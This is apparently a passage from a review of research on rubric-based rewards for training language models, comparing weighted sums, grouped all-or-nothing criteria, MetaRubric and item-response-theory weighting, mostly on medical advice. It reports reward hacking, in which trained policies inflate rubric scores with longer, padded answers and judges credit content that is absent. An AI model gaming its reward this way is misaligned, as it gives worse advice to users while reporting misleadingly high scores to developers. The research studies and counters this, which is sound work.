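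If the criteria in a group are met independently, the benefit of improving one is proportional to the chance that the answer meets all the others. With four other criteria, that chance is 6 per cent if each is met half the time and 66 per cent if each is met 90 per cent of the time. A policy therefore gains most by completing groups that are nearly complete, and little by meeting scattered criteria across other groups.

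ProRubric also has a language model rewrite each group as a short description that ends with a reason to fail it, such as presenting the situation as non-urgent. The judge gives one verdict on each description, so it has to decide whether everything in the group holds, and no program multiplies separate verdicts. It returns only two to five verdicts per answer instead of 20 or 30, although the researchers didn't measure the saving.

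ProRubric scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, but its all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be the reason it works. A version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness, and one that gave a single overall score based on the original checklist did as well as ProRubric on both measures. None of the three gives points for a criterion by itself. In this setting, criteria were more useful as guidance for a broader judgment than as separate rewards. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest the same.

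### How much damage remains

ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute this gap to ProRubric still adding up the groups. Because of this adding up, an answer that fails the emergency group but completes the other three earns 174 of 233 points, a reward of 0.75.

However, this can't be the main reason for the gap. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, there was nothing left to add up, but appropriateness was still only 36.9. The overall score involves no adding up by formula either, so about 17 points of the loss must have some other cause, such as what the criteria leave out or what the judge overlooks.

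A penalty for drifting from the starting model helped ProRubric more than it helped the weighted sum. With the same moderate penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage. ProRubric may be a better compromise with this penalty than without one, depending on how much a developer values coverage.

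Fine-tuning the model on answers that had scored highest against rubrics did better still in medicine, raising its appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. The same method lowered the larger model's accuracy on a graduate-level science test by 12 points. The medical comparison isn't a fair test of the rewards, because the examples add outside information about how to answer well, but it does show that selecting answers by their rubric scores need not make medical advice worse.

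AI judges did all the grading, and they disagreed about how far appropriateness fell. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured a fall of 28.1 points, while a judge from the same family as the one used in training measured 8.2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect), but the gap was wider on complex answers (0.45 against 0.57).

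The researchers also showed pairs of answers to two judges without any rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so adding up criteria doesn't always make answers worse. The science results are hard to interpret because DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave the trained model's more complete answers enough credit to outweigh their length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The judges also disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved medical answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna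 preferred the untrained model's in 80 per cent.

The researchers attribute the differences between subjects to the many medical criteria that only require an answer to mention something. In medicine, mentioning an item earned 32 per cent as much reward as adding real content did. In writing it earned 7 per cent, and in science it slightly lowered the reward. This explanation fits the pattern reasonably well, but the researchers say they can't separate the effect of the subject from that of how its rubrics were written.

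### Bad arithmetic or missing criteria?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same reversal and attributed it to the rubrics. The researchers first measured how much of the problem came from wrong verdicts by the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three more capable models check the criteria that the judge newly credited the policy with satisfying. During medical training, the share of this new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

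Even with a strong judge, training made answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise, according to ratings made without the rubrics. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts, but the same judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6 per cent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or bore its reader. A policy can therefore raise its score by writing more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

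The instructions for the judges "without rubrics" still listed five qualities to rate before giving an overall score, including conciseness and relevance, and told them to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with errors. That makes their preference for the original model less surprising. The group never trained a model on a rubric with the missing criteria added, so, as it acknowledges, its evidence about the cause is only correlational.

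*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an experiment close to this. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, asking whether the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. These are the appropriateness scores:

| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
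| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The added criterion improved the weighted sum by 8.2 points, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Combining the added criterion with one overall score recovered 18.1 of the 28.1 points lost, close to the total of the two separate gains, so both explanations seem partly right. The paper's claim that the medical criteria did not cause the loss is too strong, since a single extra criterion recovered so much of it.

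The experiment's design favors the idea that criteria are missing, because the new criterion covers almost exactly what the physicians' criteria test and carries a lot of weight, about a fifth of the total for a rubric with four groups. The experiment shows how much a designer gains from knowing what is missing, but a designer without the physicians' criteria might not have thought to add this one.

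Grouping criteria also risks giving credit to incomplete answers. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In the largest category, with a third of the cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. ProRubric's groups require many things at once, so they need a judge that carefully checks for all of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a different defence, leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that a model can't easily exploit it with a fixed template.

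### Credit for content that isn't there

Some wrong verdicts remain even when nothing in the answer supports them. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

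To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could justify it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, they still gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases, respectively. Removing the required content therefore made surprisingly little difference, especially to GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge.

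Their method asks the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the answer's claims are supported. The credit for each criterion is the lowest of the three scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, the answer gets 0.1, whereas an average would give it 0.6. The method also revises the wording and weights of the criteria during training, based on the policy's mistakes.

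Compared with ordinary training against a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models. On the hard part of HealthBench, it raised the accuracy score by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Most of the PubMedQA gain was possible without MetaRubric, since Dr. GRPO, a modified training algorithm, came within 2 points of it on all three models. In a test with one model, removing the checks for content and support lowered the HealthBench score by 1.2 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2. Each result comes from a single training run, so these scores are weaker evidence that MetaRubric fixes the problem than the deletion test is that the problem exists.

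### Weighting criteria by what they reveal

A weighted sum gives two answers the same reward whenever their points add up to the same total. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, separate such answers with a method from exam design. They treat each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

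$$P = \Phi\big(a(z - b)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like $\sigma$. A small network predicts $a$ and $b$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, allowing for a prior assumption that most answers are near average.

About 98 per cent of average answers ($z = 0$) meet a criterion with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of $b = -2$. Meeting this criterion barely raises the estimate of an answer's quality, while failing it pulls the estimate down about 43 times as strongly. Easy advice that every answer includes therefore does little to make up for an unusual omission. But difficulty does not measure importance. If most of the policy's answers omit an emergency referral, the method treats the referral as a hard criterion, and omitting it lowers the estimate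 only slightly.

Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B's answers met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria with this method than with a weighted sum. Two other models did about equally well with either. The method also produced shorter answers, which is encouraging given the weighted sum's results in medicine. But these scores mostly measure how much the answers cover, and the group didn't separately test whether the answers were appropriate.

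The larger benefit may be less time spent judging. The method can use Fisher information, which also measures the value of a preference label, to estimate which criteria would be most informative about the current answers. When it judged only half the criteria, its average score stayed within 0.1 points of a weighted sum that used all of them. Choosing half at random lowered the weighted sum's score by 2.3 points. In medicine and science, the selective method roughly halved judging time and shortened each training step by 24 to 29 per cent.

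All of this assumes that a rubric's criteria measure one shared quality. Yazdani and colleagues found that a single quality explained most of the dependence between verdicts in their data, but they suggest using several for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. Rubrics for medical advice may need several, since training on a weighted sum moved coverage and appropriateness in opposite directions.
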